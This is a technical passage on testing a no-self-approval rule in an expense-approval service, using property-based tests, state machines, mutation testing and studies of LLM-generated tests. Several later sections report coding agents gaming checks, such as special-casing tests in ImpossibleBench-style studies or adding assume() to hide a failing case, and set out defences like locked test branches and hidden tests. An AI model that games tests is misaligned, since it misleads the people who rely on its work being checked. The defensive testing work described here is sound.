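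Haeri and Ghelichi then showed the test-writing model the code of 24 faulty drafts. With the list of rules, its tests still caught all 24 faults. With only the edge-case instruction, its tests caught none, down from 7 before it saw the code. The researchers concluded that a test author who reads faulty code tends to treat the fault as intended.

An agent cannot reliably supply the missing rules. When a model derived them from the description alone, its tests caught 47% of the faults. With a prompt to prioritize errors and boundary conditions, its tests caught every fault but also rejected correct code in 33% of checks, because the model had invented some requirements. An agent that guesses at approval rules could make a similar error, for instance by forbidding Bob to approve a report because he corrected a typo in it.

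The size of these effects is uncertain. Most of the tasks were small single functions, and none concerned who may approve what. The advantage disappeared on well-specified programming puzzles. The same test-writing model, accessed through a different service, caught all 30 faulty drafts with the edge-case instruction alone. The result for test writers who see the code is more relevant here because coding agents normally see it.

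Evidence from larger programs supports this. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) took 145 past changes to three large Python projects and introduced small faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and ordinary test generators would have discarded these revealing tests because they keep only tests that pass on the current code. The researchers tracked the enforcing tests through later changes to each project, and 83% to 91% still enforced their fault at the end.

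Between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests expected an exception, as negative tests do. Suppose a developer types `!=` instead of `==` in the guard, so that the handler refuses Bob and lets Alice approve her own report. A test generated from that code could assert that Bob gets `Forbidden` when he tries to approve Alice's report, and a reviewer might take it for a sensible security test. The positive control contradicts that test because it requires Bob's approval to succeed.

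A written requirement helps only if the model turns it into the right expected outcome. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had five models write test oracles from plain-language requirements for ten real bugs, and the results varied considerably across bugs and models. A person can check the expected outcomes for the no-self-approval rule in a few minutes because there are only six combinations of submitter and caller.

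Once those outcomes are fixed, reading the code becomes useful again. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared two agents that used property-based tests on 25 applications built by AI agents. One agent wrote down rules from a requirements document before opening the code, then searched the code for ways to break them. The other received only the code. Together they found 169 distinct candidate bugs, of which 56 came only from the agent that started with the requirements and 43 only from the other. The 56 tended to be violations of documented workflows, which would include self-approval. For the expense service, the same approach would mean first deciding what should happen to Alice, Bob and Carol, then reading the code to find the routes they could use.

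## Property-based tests over submitters, approvers and sequences of actions

The negative tests in the previous section use fixed users and steps. A property-based test instead checks a general statement against many generated inputs. For the expense service, the statement could be that an approver can approve any report except their own, with a software library picking the submitters and approvers.

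In this simple form, the test adds little to a well-chosen negative test, and it can easily pass without generating a self-approval. The method is more useful for sequences of actions, because few people would think of every order of edits, rejections and delegations that might bypass the guard.

### Generators, properties and shrinking

A property-based test needs a generator, which produces random inputs, and a property, which must be true for each of them. When an input makes the property false, the library shrinks it by searching for a simpler input that still fails. Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, demonstrates this with the false property that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. QuickCheck, the Haskell library that pioneered the method, almost always reports the list [0, 1] as the counterexample, because the list has to contain two different numbers and 0 and 1 are the smallest.

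Hypothesis is the most popular library of this kind for Python, and it calls its generators strategies. A first version of the approval test might be:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

user_ids = st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=10_000)

def attempt(action, *args):
    try:
        action(*args)
    except Forbidden:
        pass

@given(submitter_id=user_ids, caller_id=user_ids)
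def test_only_others_can_approve(submitter_id, caller_id):
    submitter = approver_with_id(submitter_id)
    caller = approver_with_id(caller_id)
    report = submitted_report(by=submitter)
    attempt(approve_report, caller, report.id)
    approved = Report.get(report.id).status == "approved"
    assert approved == (submitter_id != caller_id)
```

The helper `approver_with_id` finds or creates a user who has the approver role, so the role check never causes a refusal. The last line requires approval to fail when the IDs match and to succeed when they differ, which covers both the forbidden case and the positive control. It also reads the stored status, so a guard that refuses only after saving the approval would fail the test.

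Hughes warns against repeating the implementation in the test, since any misconception in the code would probably end up in the test too. The test above avoids this by taking its expected outcome from the written rule and two IDs selected within the test.

On the broken handler, the first failure might involve user 7,412 as both submitter and approver. Hypothesis would normally shrink that to user 1 in both roles, which is easier to read.

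### The chance of drawing the same person twice

The test finds the fault only if it draws the same user twice. Suppose it picks the submitter and the caller independently and uniformly from n users. The two match with probability 1/n, so the chance of at least one match in 100 draws is

1 − (1 − 1/n)¹⁰⁰

| Users | Chance of testing a self-approval in 100 draws |
|---|---|
| 3 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 99.997% |
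| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |

With 10,000 users, reaching a 95% chance would take about 30,000 draws. Realistic roles lower the chance further. If only one user in ten were an approver, the figure for 100 users would fall from 63% to 9.5%, because the role check would refuse most self-approvals even if the separation-of-duty rule were broken.

Hughes's lecture slides, *Effective properties*, describe a small program in which coins have values from 0 to 1,000,000. The property that no two coins are equal is false, but it passed 10,000 tests. If values are drawn uniformly, the chance of finding a counterexample in that many tests is about 1%.

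Hypothesis does not draw uniformly, so these figures do not predict its behaviour. According to Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution*, the library favours the ends of a range and tries constants that it finds in the source code. It also replays earlier inputs with one part copied over another, to find bugs that appear only when two fields have the same value. This should make a self-approval much more likely than in the table, but it does not guarantee one. Users can choose only which inputs are possible, not how often each occurs, and the developers change the frequencies whenever they see an improvement.

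Some tests cannot produce a match at all. A developer may create both people inside the test:

```python
    submitter = new_user(roles=["employee", "approver"])
    caller = new_user(roles=["employee", "approver"])
```

The database gives every new user a different ID, so even a million runs would include no self-approval. Adding `assume(submitter_id != caller_id)` also excludes self-approval, because it tells Hypothesis to discard inputs where the two IDs match. An AI agent might add that line to make a failing test pass.

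### Making sure the case occurs

The simplest remedy is to draw both the submitter and the approver from a small shared pool, such as `st.sampled_from([alice, bob, carol])`. Even with uniform draws, the chance of never picking Alice for both roles in 100 attempts would be (8/9)¹⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 100,000.

A developer can also force the case. Hypothesis' *API Reference* describes an `@example` decorator whose inputs always run before any generated ones:

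```python
@example(submitter_id=1, caller_id=1)
```

Hughes does much the same with a separate property. In a test of a key-value data structure, two independently generated keys were equal in only about 3.3% of cases, so Hughes kept the general property and added another that uses the same key in both places.

With three users, it is easy to try every pair. Python's pytest can do so without any random generation:

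```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("submitter", [alice, bob, carol])
@pytest.mark.parametrize("caller", [alice, bob, carol])
def test_every_pair(submitter, caller):
    report = submitted_report(by=submitter)
    attempt(approve_report, caller, report.id)
    approved = Report.get(report.id).status == "approved"
    assert approved == (caller in [alice, bob] and caller != submitter)
```

This makes nine pairs, the six cases from the first section plus three with Bob as the submitter. Bob cannot submit a report himself, but an import or an administrator's correction could put his ID on one. Four of the nine pairs should end in approval. The broken handler allows six, because it also accepts Alice–Alice and Bob–Bob.

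For a single approval, this version is the best of the three because it is complete and gives the same result on every run. Generated inputs become useful when something else about the report affects the outcome. For example, if a shortcut in the code skips the guard for claims under 50 euros, a test that always uses a 200-euro hotel bill will miss it, but one that also generates the amount may well find it.

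Whichever remedy a team uses with random generation, it should count the self-approval attempts that are generated. Hughes's lecture illustrates this with a function that adds two coins and has a fault at the maximum value. Unit tests covered all of its code and passed. When Hughes labelled the generated inputs, none of 10,000 fell near the maximum. A generator that favoured the extremes then exposed the fault on its first test. In Hypothesis, a call such as `event("self-approval attempt")` adds a count to the test statistics. A count of zero does not fail the test, so somebody has to check the statistics.

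Running the suite more often may not help. On a continuous-integration server, which runs the tests after every change, Hypothesis by default derives its random choices from the test function, so it generates the same inputs on every run until somebody changes the test or upgrades Hypothesis or Python. If those 100 inputs include no self-approval, repeating them won't test one. The documentation suggests a longer nightly run with fresh random choices alongside the repeatable one.

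### Testing sequences of actions

A guard can give the right answer for all nine pairs and still fail after a particular history. Shukla and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, report such a fault in a photo-sharing application. Under its requirements, following a public account takes effect immediately. One test tried the follow after each of six histories between a pair of accounts, and it worked after five. In the sixth, the follower had sent a request while the account was private, and the owner had then made it public. The old request stayed pending and blocked every later attempt.

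The expense service has too many possible histories for anyone to list. Six kinds of action, each open to three people, give 18 choices at every step and about 1.9 million five-step sequences, even with a single report.

Hypothesis can generate such sequences through a state machine, a test class that defines the possible actions and leaves their order to the library. Hypothesis' *Stateful tests* explains the main parts. A rule is a method that performs one action. A bundle collects values that rules return, so that later rules can use them again. An invariant is a method that runs after every step. A machine for the expense service could look like this:

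```python
from hypothesis import strategies as st
from hypothesis.stateful import (
    Bundle, RuleBasedStateMachine, invariant, rule)

USERS = {"alice": alice, "bob": bob, "carol": carol}
people = st.sampled_from(["alice", "bob", "carol"])
employees = st.sampled_from(["alice", "carol"])
approvers = st.sampled_from(["alice", "bob"])

class Approvals(RuleBasedStateMachine):
    reports = Bundle("reports")

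    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        reset_database()          # keeps the three users
        self.status = {}          # expected status of each report
        self.submitters = {}      # everyone who has been its submitter
        self.delegations = set()  # pairs of (approver, delegate)

    @rule(target=reports, person=employees)
    def submit(self, person):
        report = submit_report(USERS[person]).id
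        self.status[report] = "submitted"
        self.submitters[report] = {person}
        return report

    @rule(report=reports, person=people, new_submitter=employees)
    def edit(self, report, person, new_submitter):
        attempt(edit_report, USERS[person], report,
                {"submitter_id": USERS[new_submitter].id})
        if self.status[report] != "approved":
            self.submitters[report].add(new_submitter)

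    @rule(owner=approvers, to=people)
    def delegate(self, owner, to):
        attempt(delegate_approvals, USERS[owner], USERS[to])
        self.delegations.add((owner, to))

    @rule(report=reports, person=approvers)
    def reject(self, report, person):
        attempt(reject_report, USERS[person], report)
        if self.status[report] == "submitted":
            self.status[report] = "rejected"

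    @rule(report=reports, person=employees)
    def resubmit(self, report, person):
        attempt(resubmit_report, USERS[person], report)
        if self.status[report] == "rejected":
            self.status[report] = "submitted"
            self.submitters[report].add(person)

@rule(report=reports, person=people, authority=approvers)
    def approve(self, report, person, authority):
        attempt(approve_report, USERS[person], report, USERS[authority])
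        may_act = (person == authority
                   or (authority, person) in self.delegations)
        conflict = {person, authority} & self.submitters[report]
        if self.status[report] == "submitted" and may_act and not conflict:
            self.status[report] = "approved"

    @invariant()
    def stored_status_is_as_expected(self):
        for report, expected in self.status.items():
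            assert Report.get(report).status == expected

TestApprovals = Approvals.TestCase
```

In this version of the service, anyone may edit a report or correct who is listed as its submitter until somebody approves it. The approval function takes a third argument, the person whose authority the caller is using. In an ordinary approval, that person is the caller. The tests check the stricter rule from the section on stating the rule, that neither the caller nor the person whose authority they use may ever have been the report's submitter.

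Each rule performs an action on the real service and then updates the test's record of what should have happened. The invariant compares that record with the service's state after every step. If the service allows a self-approval, its status for that report will be "approved" while the test's record still has "submitted". If the service refuses every approval, the two will differ the first time Bob tries to approve one of Alice's reports, so the same test also checks that permitted approvals succeed.

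The rules include forbidden actions by design. Hypothesis preconditions skip a rule when it does not apply, which saves time when most random actions would be meaningless. But a precondition that limited `approve` to permitted callers would be a mistake, because the machine would never attempt a self-approval and the test would pass even with the broken handler.

The small pool matters more here than in the single-approval test. By default, Hypothesis runs 100 sequences of up to 50 steps each, or 5,000 steps at most. If it made every choice uniformly, about 830 of those steps would be approvals, and in about 70 of those Alice would try to approve, on her own authority, a report she had submitted. With 10,000 possible callers, the expected number of attempts by a submitter to approve their own report would be below 0.1.

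### A fault that the stored records hide

Suppose a developer has already repaired the broken handler. It now refuses reports that are not awaiting approval, checks that any delegation exists, and compares `report.submitter_id` with both the caller and the person whose authority they use. It passes the test of all nine pairs. Hypothesis would run the state machine and shrink a failing sequence to something like this:

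```
AssertionError: assert 'approved' == 'submitted'

state = Approvals()
var1 = state.submit(person='alice')
state.edit(new_submitter='carol', person='alice', report=var1)
state.approve(authority='alice', person='alice', report=var1)
state.teardown()
```

The original failure might have had 40 steps and several reports. Shrinking removes everything that the failure does not need, and a developer can paste the remaining lines into an ordinary test. If Carol has user ID 3, the three steps have these effects:

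| Step | Stored `report.submitter_id` | Submitters in the test's record | Stored status | Expected status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice submits the report | 1 | Alice | submitted | submitted |
| Alice changes its submitter to Carol | 3 | Alice, Carol | submitted | submitted |
| Alice approves it | 3 | Alice, Carol | **approved** | **submitted** |

The guard compares Alice's ID with Carol's, finds that they differ and allows the approval. The final records also satisfy the basic invariant, since `approval.approver_id` is 1 and `report.submitter_id` is 3. A state machine that checked the invariant by reading both values from the database would pass. The machine above fails only because it stores separately the fact that Alice submitted the report.

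*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) studied this weakness in an air traffic control simulator. One property-based test checks the width of the oval that an aircraft flies while it waits to land. Canedo introduced a fault in a table of speeds, which made the oval 24% too narrow. The test tolerates an error of only 6%, but it passed because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed. When Canedo rewrote the test to take the expected width from published flight procedures, it caught 8 more of 46 deliberate faults with no change to the simulator's code. When Canedo instead made a sound test depend on the code it was checking, that test lost 4 of 19. The measurements come from one system and one author, but the mechanism is the same in the expense service, where the edit changes both the value that the guard reads and the value that a careless test would compare it with.

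The developer might repair the fault by storing every submitter in a list and having the guard check the whole list. If the resubmission handler starts a new list each time, the machine can find the gap described earlier, in which Alice approves her own report after it is rejected and Carol resubmits it. The developer might instead ban changes to the submitter. The `edit` rule would then have to change too, because it would otherwise record submitters that the service never accepted. The test's record is a second implementation of the approval rules that somebody has to keep up to date.

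The machine performs one action at a time, so it cannot find faults that need two simultaneous requests. Shukla and colleagues describe such a fault in an application for storing source code. Two people saved changes to the same branch at once, and the server accepted both, but one set of changes disappeared from the history. An approval handler could have a similar fault if somebody changes the submitter after the guard reads it but before the handler saves the approval.

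### How many faults property-based tests find

The largest measurement comes from *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (2025). Ravi and Coblenz analysed 426 programs that use Hypothesis, then tested the suites of 40 projects with mutants, copies of a program with one deliberate fault each. On average, a property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as a unit test.

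In total, however, Canedo reports that unit tests caught more mutants in the same study, presumably because the projects had far more of them than property-based tests. Of the 1,610 mutants caught, unit tests caught 1,365 and property-based tests 467. Only about one in seven of these mutants were caught by both kinds of test, so neither kind could replace the other.

Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 short functions with known faults. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13.

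Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of generated inputs. The first 20 inputs exposed 76% of the mutants that property-based tests caught. Most of these faults must have affected a large share of possible inputs. If the generator draws from 10,000 users, a missing guard affects only one pair in 10,000, so the result is no reason to expect 20 inputs, or even 100, to find it. Shrinking the pool of users raises the odds with much less computation than adding inputs.

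### When an AI agent writes the properties

Many developers find it hard to choose good properties, and AI agents can now do much of that work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent read Python code and its documentation, propose properties, test them with Hypothesis and report the failures it classified as genuine. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, worked through 933 modules from 100 popular packages and produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

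Two of the researchers checked 50 of the reports, chosen at random after a filter had removed the lowest-scoring fifth. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid bugs worth reporting to the package's maintainers. Their initial agreement was low, so the percentages are rough. Of the 21 reports that scored highest on a later rubric, 18 were valid. One concerned NumPy, a widely used numerical package, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did. The maintainers accepted a fix.

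The agent's instructions limit it to properties explicitly supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms in an established package. But for the broken handler, it would probably rule out the property that matters, a ban on self-approval, because there is no mention of self-approval in that code.

Shukla and colleagues compared an adapted version of this agent, which works only from the code, with an agent that starts from the requirements. Coding agents had built all 25 applications from product requirements documents. Both testing agents used Claude Opus 5. A separate AI reviewer, which wasn't told which agent wrote each test, decided which failures were real and which had the same cause.

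| | Requirements first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Tests linked to a candidate bug | 34% | 13% |
| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this agent alone | 56 | 43 |
| – faults in state and lifecycle | 19 | 5 |
| – faults in access control and identity | 6 | 5 |

Both agents found the remaining 70 of the 169 candidates. The difference between 126 and 113 is not statistically significant, and when the researchers ran each agent twice more, the code-only agent found more both times. The agents differed more consistently in the kinds of bug they found. The requirements-first agent found more records entering a state that the product forbids, and the code-only agent found more crashes and unchecked inputs.

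Self-approval could count as either a forbidden change of state or an access-control fault. The requirements-first agent had a clear advantage on forbidden state changes but almost none on access-control faults, so the study doesn't show how much the method would help with this rule.

In one case, access to the requirements did help. In a chat application, members with permission to remove others could remove anyone who did not outrank them, so two members of equal rank could remove each other. The code implemented this rule twice, in the check that decides whether to show the "kick" button and in the handler that removes the member. The two copies disagreed about equal ranks, and both agents noticed. The code-only agent had tested only whether the copies matched, and it proposed changing the correct handler to match the incorrect button check. The other agent, which could consult the requirements,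 proposed the right repair. An expense service might likewise hide the "approve" button from submitters but let the handler accept their approvals of their own expenses. A test that checks only whether the two agree would pass if somebody resolved the mismatch by showing submitters the button.

Requirements alone are not enough either. In another experiment, one agent wrote its list of invariants from the requirements and could not add to it after reading the code. It found 78 candidate bugs, while an agent that derived its list from the code found 117. The main method therefore starts with the requirements but lets the agent add invariants later.

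The researchers had no complete list of the bugs in these applications, so nobody knows how many both agents missed. Two of the researchers checked 25 of the candidates by hand and judged all of them genuine, though four were of doubtful practical importance. The two agents' instructions differed in other ways besides access to the requirements, so that access alone may not explain the smaller number of tests.

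### When the specification leaves out the rule

The requirements for the 25 applications were thorough, and Shukla and colleagues expect their method to do worse with thin or outdated ones. The typical request for an expense service, in which employees submit reports and approvers approve them, is thin. An agent that derives its invariants from that request would test that Carol cannot approve anything and that Bob can, but it would have no stated reason to test whether Alice can approve her own report.

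An agent might test self-approval anyway, from general knowledge of how companies handle money, and see the approval succeed. It would then have to decide whether it had found a bug. Both agents in the study follow the same checklist for this. One example of a false alarm in the checklist is a failure of a property that the tester assumed but that is not stated in the code. The suggested response to false alarms is to restrict the generated inputs, for instance with `assume()`, which could remove self-approval from the test. The checklist also includes whether a failure violates reasonable expectations, so a capable agent might still report it, but a team should not depend on that.

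The remedy is to state the rule in the requirements precisely enough to test: "Nobody may approve a report if they, or the person whose authority they are using, have ever been its submitter." Haeri and Ghelichi likewise found that tests improve mainly when their author receives the missing rules. Omissions also become easier to spot, because the requirements-first agent keeps its invariants in a plain-language file, where somebody in finance can check for the no-self-approval rule without reading code.

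## Measuring whether tests would notice a missing guard

A team that has written these tests, or received them from an AI agent, still needs to know whether any of them would fail without the guard. Line coverage, the usual measure of a test suite, cannot show this because it measures only the share of the program's existing lines that the tests execute. The two role tests in the first section cover every line of the broken handler, even though the guard is missing.

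Coverage helps a little once the guard exists. If no test attempts a self-approval, the guard's `raise Forbidden()` never runs, and the coverage tool marks that line as uncovered. But the tool counts the line as covered as soon as any test runs it, even a test that never checks the outcome.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults by adding them on purpose. A tool or a developer makes a set of mutants, each a copy of the program with one fault added, and runs the tests on every one. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. A surviving mutant, one that no test kills, usually points to a missing or weak test.

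Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original. Swapping the role check and the guard, for example, changes nothing that a test could observe, since both refuse with the same error and neither touches the data. These are equivalent mutants, and no method can identify all of them. The mutation score leaves them out:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

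The mutation score depends on which program the tool mutates. If the handler checks roles but has no guard against self-approval, the tool can delete the role check, and the role tests will kill that mutant. It cannot delete the missing guard, so the tests could score well even though the handler allows self-approval.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines this limit with 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for Java methods with known bugs. When working from the corrected code, models whose tests killed more mutants also caught more real bugs (a correlation of 0.86). When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage had little relation to whether the tests found the bug. The researchers did not calculate mutation scores for the buggy code because mutation testing discards tests that fail on the current program,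 as do the test generators mentioned earlier.

### Six mutants of the expense handler

The mutants therefore have to start from a correct handler. This one includes the delegation and the permanent list of submitters from earlier sections:

```python
def approve_report(caller, report_id, authority=None):
    authority = authority or caller
    report = Report.get(report_id)
    if not may_act(caller, authority) or report.status != "submitted":
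        raise Forbidden()

    # The guard
    submitters = set(report.all_submitter_ids)
    if not submitters or submitters & {caller.id, authority.id}:
        raise Forbidden()

    report.status = "approved"
    report.save()
    Approval.create(report_id=report.id, approver_id=caller.id,
                    authority_id=authority.id)
```

The function `may_act` checks that the authority is an approver and that the caller is either that person or their delegate. A separate bulk handler repeats all the checks for each report in a batch.

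The table compares the Carol and Alice tests from the section on negative tests with the state machine from the previous section. The Alice test here keeps Bob's positive control but leaves out the other, in which Alice approves one of Carol's reports.

| Mutant | What changes | Carol test | Alice test with Bob's control | State machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard deleted | Nobody compares the IDs | survives | **killed** | **killed** |
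| Comparison inverted | Only submitters can approve | survives | **killed** | **killed** |
| Submitter replaced by last editor | The guard checks `report.last_editor_id` | survives | survives | **killed** |
| Identity replaced by role | The guard refuses anyone with the employee role | survives | survives | **killed** |
| Guard missing from the bulk route | Only single approvals have the guard | survives | survives | survives |
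| Guard placed after the write | The handler saves the approval, then refuses | survives | **killed** | **killed** |
| **Mutation score** | | **0 of 6** | **3 of 6** | **5 of 6** |

The Carol test kills no mutants, and its score of zero shows that it passes vacuously. An ordinary test report would show only that it passed.

The last-editor mutant survives the Alice test because the service records the submitter as a report's first editor. Nobody else edits the report in that test, so the submitter and last-editor IDs stay the same. The state machine kills the mutant when Bob edits Alice's report and Alice then approves it.

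A developer who reads "submitters may not approve" as a statement about roles might write the role mutant, which turns the dynamic rule into a static one. The shortened test still passes, because Alice cannot approve her own report and Bob, who is only an approver, can. The missing control, which checks that Alice can approve Carol's report, would kill the mutant because the mutant blocks that approval.

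A subtler version of the role mutant compares the caller's set of roles with the submitter's. It survives even the state machine, because Alice, Bob and Carol have different sets of roles, so comparing roles gives the same answers as comparing IDs. To kill it, the tests need a fourth user, Dan, who, like Alice, is both an employee and an approver. The mutant would wrongly stop him from approving her reports.

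The bulk mutant survives because none of the three tests calls the bulk route. The route tests described earlier do, and they kill it.

The late guard is equivalent to the original if the web framework undoes database changes after an error and nothing has left the database before the guard runs.

A developer could add more mutants, such as one that deletes `not submitters` from the guard. That mutant would let Alice approve an imported report with no recorded submitter, but all three tests would still pass because every report in them has a submitter.

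### Mutating access-control policies

Researchers have applied the same idea to rules kept outside the application. Martin and Xie's *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (2007) defines 11 kinds of mutant for XACML, a standard policy language. Eight make a condition always true or always false, or do the same to the part of a policy that selects which requests it covers. One swaps "permit" and "deny" in a rule, and two change how the policy resolves conflicts. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) credits Martin and Xie as the first to test access policies by mutation.

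Martin and Xie generated 906 mutants from 11 policies and tried to kill them with three sets of requests. One set was random. Another was a small selection from the random set with the same coverage. The last came from a tool that compares two versions of a policy and produces requests on which they differ. These are the averages across the policies:

| Requests | Number per policy | Rules covered | Mutants killed |
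|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 88.8% | 47.1% |
| Selected from the random set | 3.6 | 88.8% | 38.3% |
| From comparing versions | 5.6 | 98.6% | 59.0% |

Even requests that covered nearly every rule missed about two-fifths of the mutants. They did worst on mutants that changed how the policy resolves conflicts, killing fewer than 11% of them, although some of these may have been equivalent to the original policy.

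Tests for self-approval can cover every rule in a policy and still miss an error in how the policy resolves conflicts between rules. For example, a policy might permit approvers to approve reports, forbid submitters to approve their own, and give the ban priority. Two requests are enough for 100% rule coverage: one from Bob, an approver, to approve Carol's report, and one from Carol, who is not an approver, to approve her own. If a mutant gives the permission priority instead, both requests still have the same result, because neither matches both rules. Detecting the mutant requires a request that does, such as one from Alice, an approver, to approve her own report. Open Policy Agent's coverage report has the same limitation.

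Later work added other kinds of mutant. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes mutants that replace one role with another and mutants that test what happens when no rule matches a request. *Text2NGAC* (2026) used eight kinds of mutant to test software that checks policies language models have extracted from text. One kind adds a permission that conflicts with an existing ban. The mutants exposed a gap in the checking software that its developers had not noticed.

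### Mutants written for a particular concern

Conventional mutation tools apply fixed changes, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, throughout a program. They can produce thousands of mutants, few of which affect self-approval. A language model can instead write mutants for one stated concern.

Meta has used this approach on its own products. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called ACH. It starts from a written description of a concern, in this case privacy faults. One agent adds a fault of that kind to a class, a unit of the program's code, to produce a mutant. A second agent judges whether the mutant behaves the same as the original. A third writes a test that must pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

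Across 10,795 classes, ACH produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed all the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of them as non-equivalent and generated 571 new tests. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that kept only tests with new coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, though they considered only 36% relevant to privacy.

Equivalent mutants were less of a problem than the theory suggests. The judging agent alone found only 47% of them. Many mutants differed from the original only in an added comment, which sometimes described a bug that the code did not contain. After the researchers removed added comments and discarded identical copies, the combined process found 96%.

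An expense team could describe its concern to such a system as "somebody approves their own report". The system would still need to start from a correct handler, because it would discard the Alice test if it started from the broken one.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's newer system, which looks for faults in a code change before it takes effect. A model infers the purpose of the change and lists ways it might go wrong. The system turns each risk into a mutant of the old version and writes a test to kill it. It then runs the test on the new version, where a failure may indicate a real bug. This method produced at least one such failure for 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% for ACH.

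Most of these failures were false alarms. The whole study generated 22,126 tests, and the team contacted engineers about 41 of the suspected bugs. The engineers confirmed eight, four of which would have caused serious failures. The system treats an unexpected change in access control as suspicious, so it might well catch a change that deletes an existing guard. It would not catch a guard that was missing from the start, because the old and new versions would behave alike.

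Outside Meta, *Test vs Mutant* (2026) alternates between an agent that writes mutants and another that writes tests to kill them. Together, the agents found more real defects than earlier tools did.

### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

All these methods depend on somebody knowing the right outcome. That is least certain when one agent writes the handler and then its tests, because a misunderstanding in the handler can carry over into the tests.

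Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tested five models on a collection of faulty programs. When a model wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, the tests detected 14% of the faults. When it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone, they detected 25%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or self-checking did not offset the harm of showing the model the code. Line coverage was mostly between 95% and 99% whichever method the model used, so a team that looked only at coverage would have missed the difference.

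A high mutation score does not solve this problem either. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 hard-to-find faults in generated code and built sets of generated tests that met targets for line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. Each kind of test set triggered wrong results from roughly a third to two-fifths of the faults but detected only 1–2% of them, mainly because the tests' expected outcomes were wrong.

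Hiding the code from a model while it writes tests helps it find bugs. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had models write tests for 318 buggy Java methods. Working from the code, a model found the bug in 45 methods on average. When the researchers replaced the code with the model's own description of what the method should do, the average rose to 73. With both the description and the code, it was only 52. However, a model describing the broken handler could still leave out the no-self-approval rule.

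An agent may also make its code fit the tests without solving the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, and the strongest models often passed them anyway. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) repeated part of this experiment with three newer models. One cheated on about a fifth of the tasks and the other two on fewer than 3%. A one-sentence instruction not to special-case the tests almost eliminated the cheating. The tasks were impossible by design, so these rates do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

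### Protecting the tests from the agent they check

The team should settle the tests before the agent writes the code. Someone in finance can approve the table of submitters and callers, and a developer or a separate agent can turn it into tests. The team should then run the Alice test on a handler without the guard and confirm that it fails. That failure kills the "guard deleted" mutant before the real guard exists.

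The build server should take the approved tests from a branch that the coding agent cannot change. The agent can still read these tests and add its own elsewhere. The test users, helper functions and build settings need the same protection, since a change to any of them can also disable a test. When the rule changes, someone other than the person directing the agent should approve the new tests.

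Locked files do not stop an agent from writing code that handles only the tested cases. In Ghosh's study, every cheat was of this kind, and no model left an altered test behind. A guard that refused only user 1 would pass the Alice test. The remedy is to run more tests, hidden from the agent, with other users and other sequences of actions. In *SpecBench* (2026), every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

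**Make the build fail if the self-approval test is absent or skipped.** Most test tools report success when somebody deletes a test or marks it to be skipped. A short script can read the results file that pytest writes and insist on particular tests:

```python
import sys
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET

REQUIRED = {"test_alice_cannot_approve_her_own_report",
            "test_every_route_has_a_decision"}

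passed = set()
for case in ET.parse("results.xml").iter("testcase"):
    if all(case.find(problem) is None
           for problem in ("skipped", "failure", "error")):
        passed.add(case.get("name"))

if REQUIRED - passed:
    sys.exit(f"Required tests did not pass: {REQUIRED - passed}")
```

If the results file is missing, the script stops with an error, so it fails closed. The build should delete any old results first, or the script might read those from an earlier run.

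The script checks test names, so a test with the right name and no assertions would satisfy it. To catch that, the build can apply a saved change that deletes the guard, run the Alice test again and require it to fail. With the guard still deleted, the build should also confirm that Bob can still approve Alice's report. Otherwise, if the change made the program crash on startup, every test would fail, and the Alice test's failure would look like evidence that it detects the missing guard. If a developer rewrites the handler and the saved change no longer applies, the build should stop until somebody updates the change.

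## Static analysis for approval code that lacks the check

The tests described so far run the application, so they can find a missing guard only on the routes they cover. A static analysis tool reads the source code instead, so it can examine every function in a project, including an importer or bulk-approval handler that no test calls. It can then report code that matches a known kind of mistake.

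### Why a missing check is harder to find than an injection flaw

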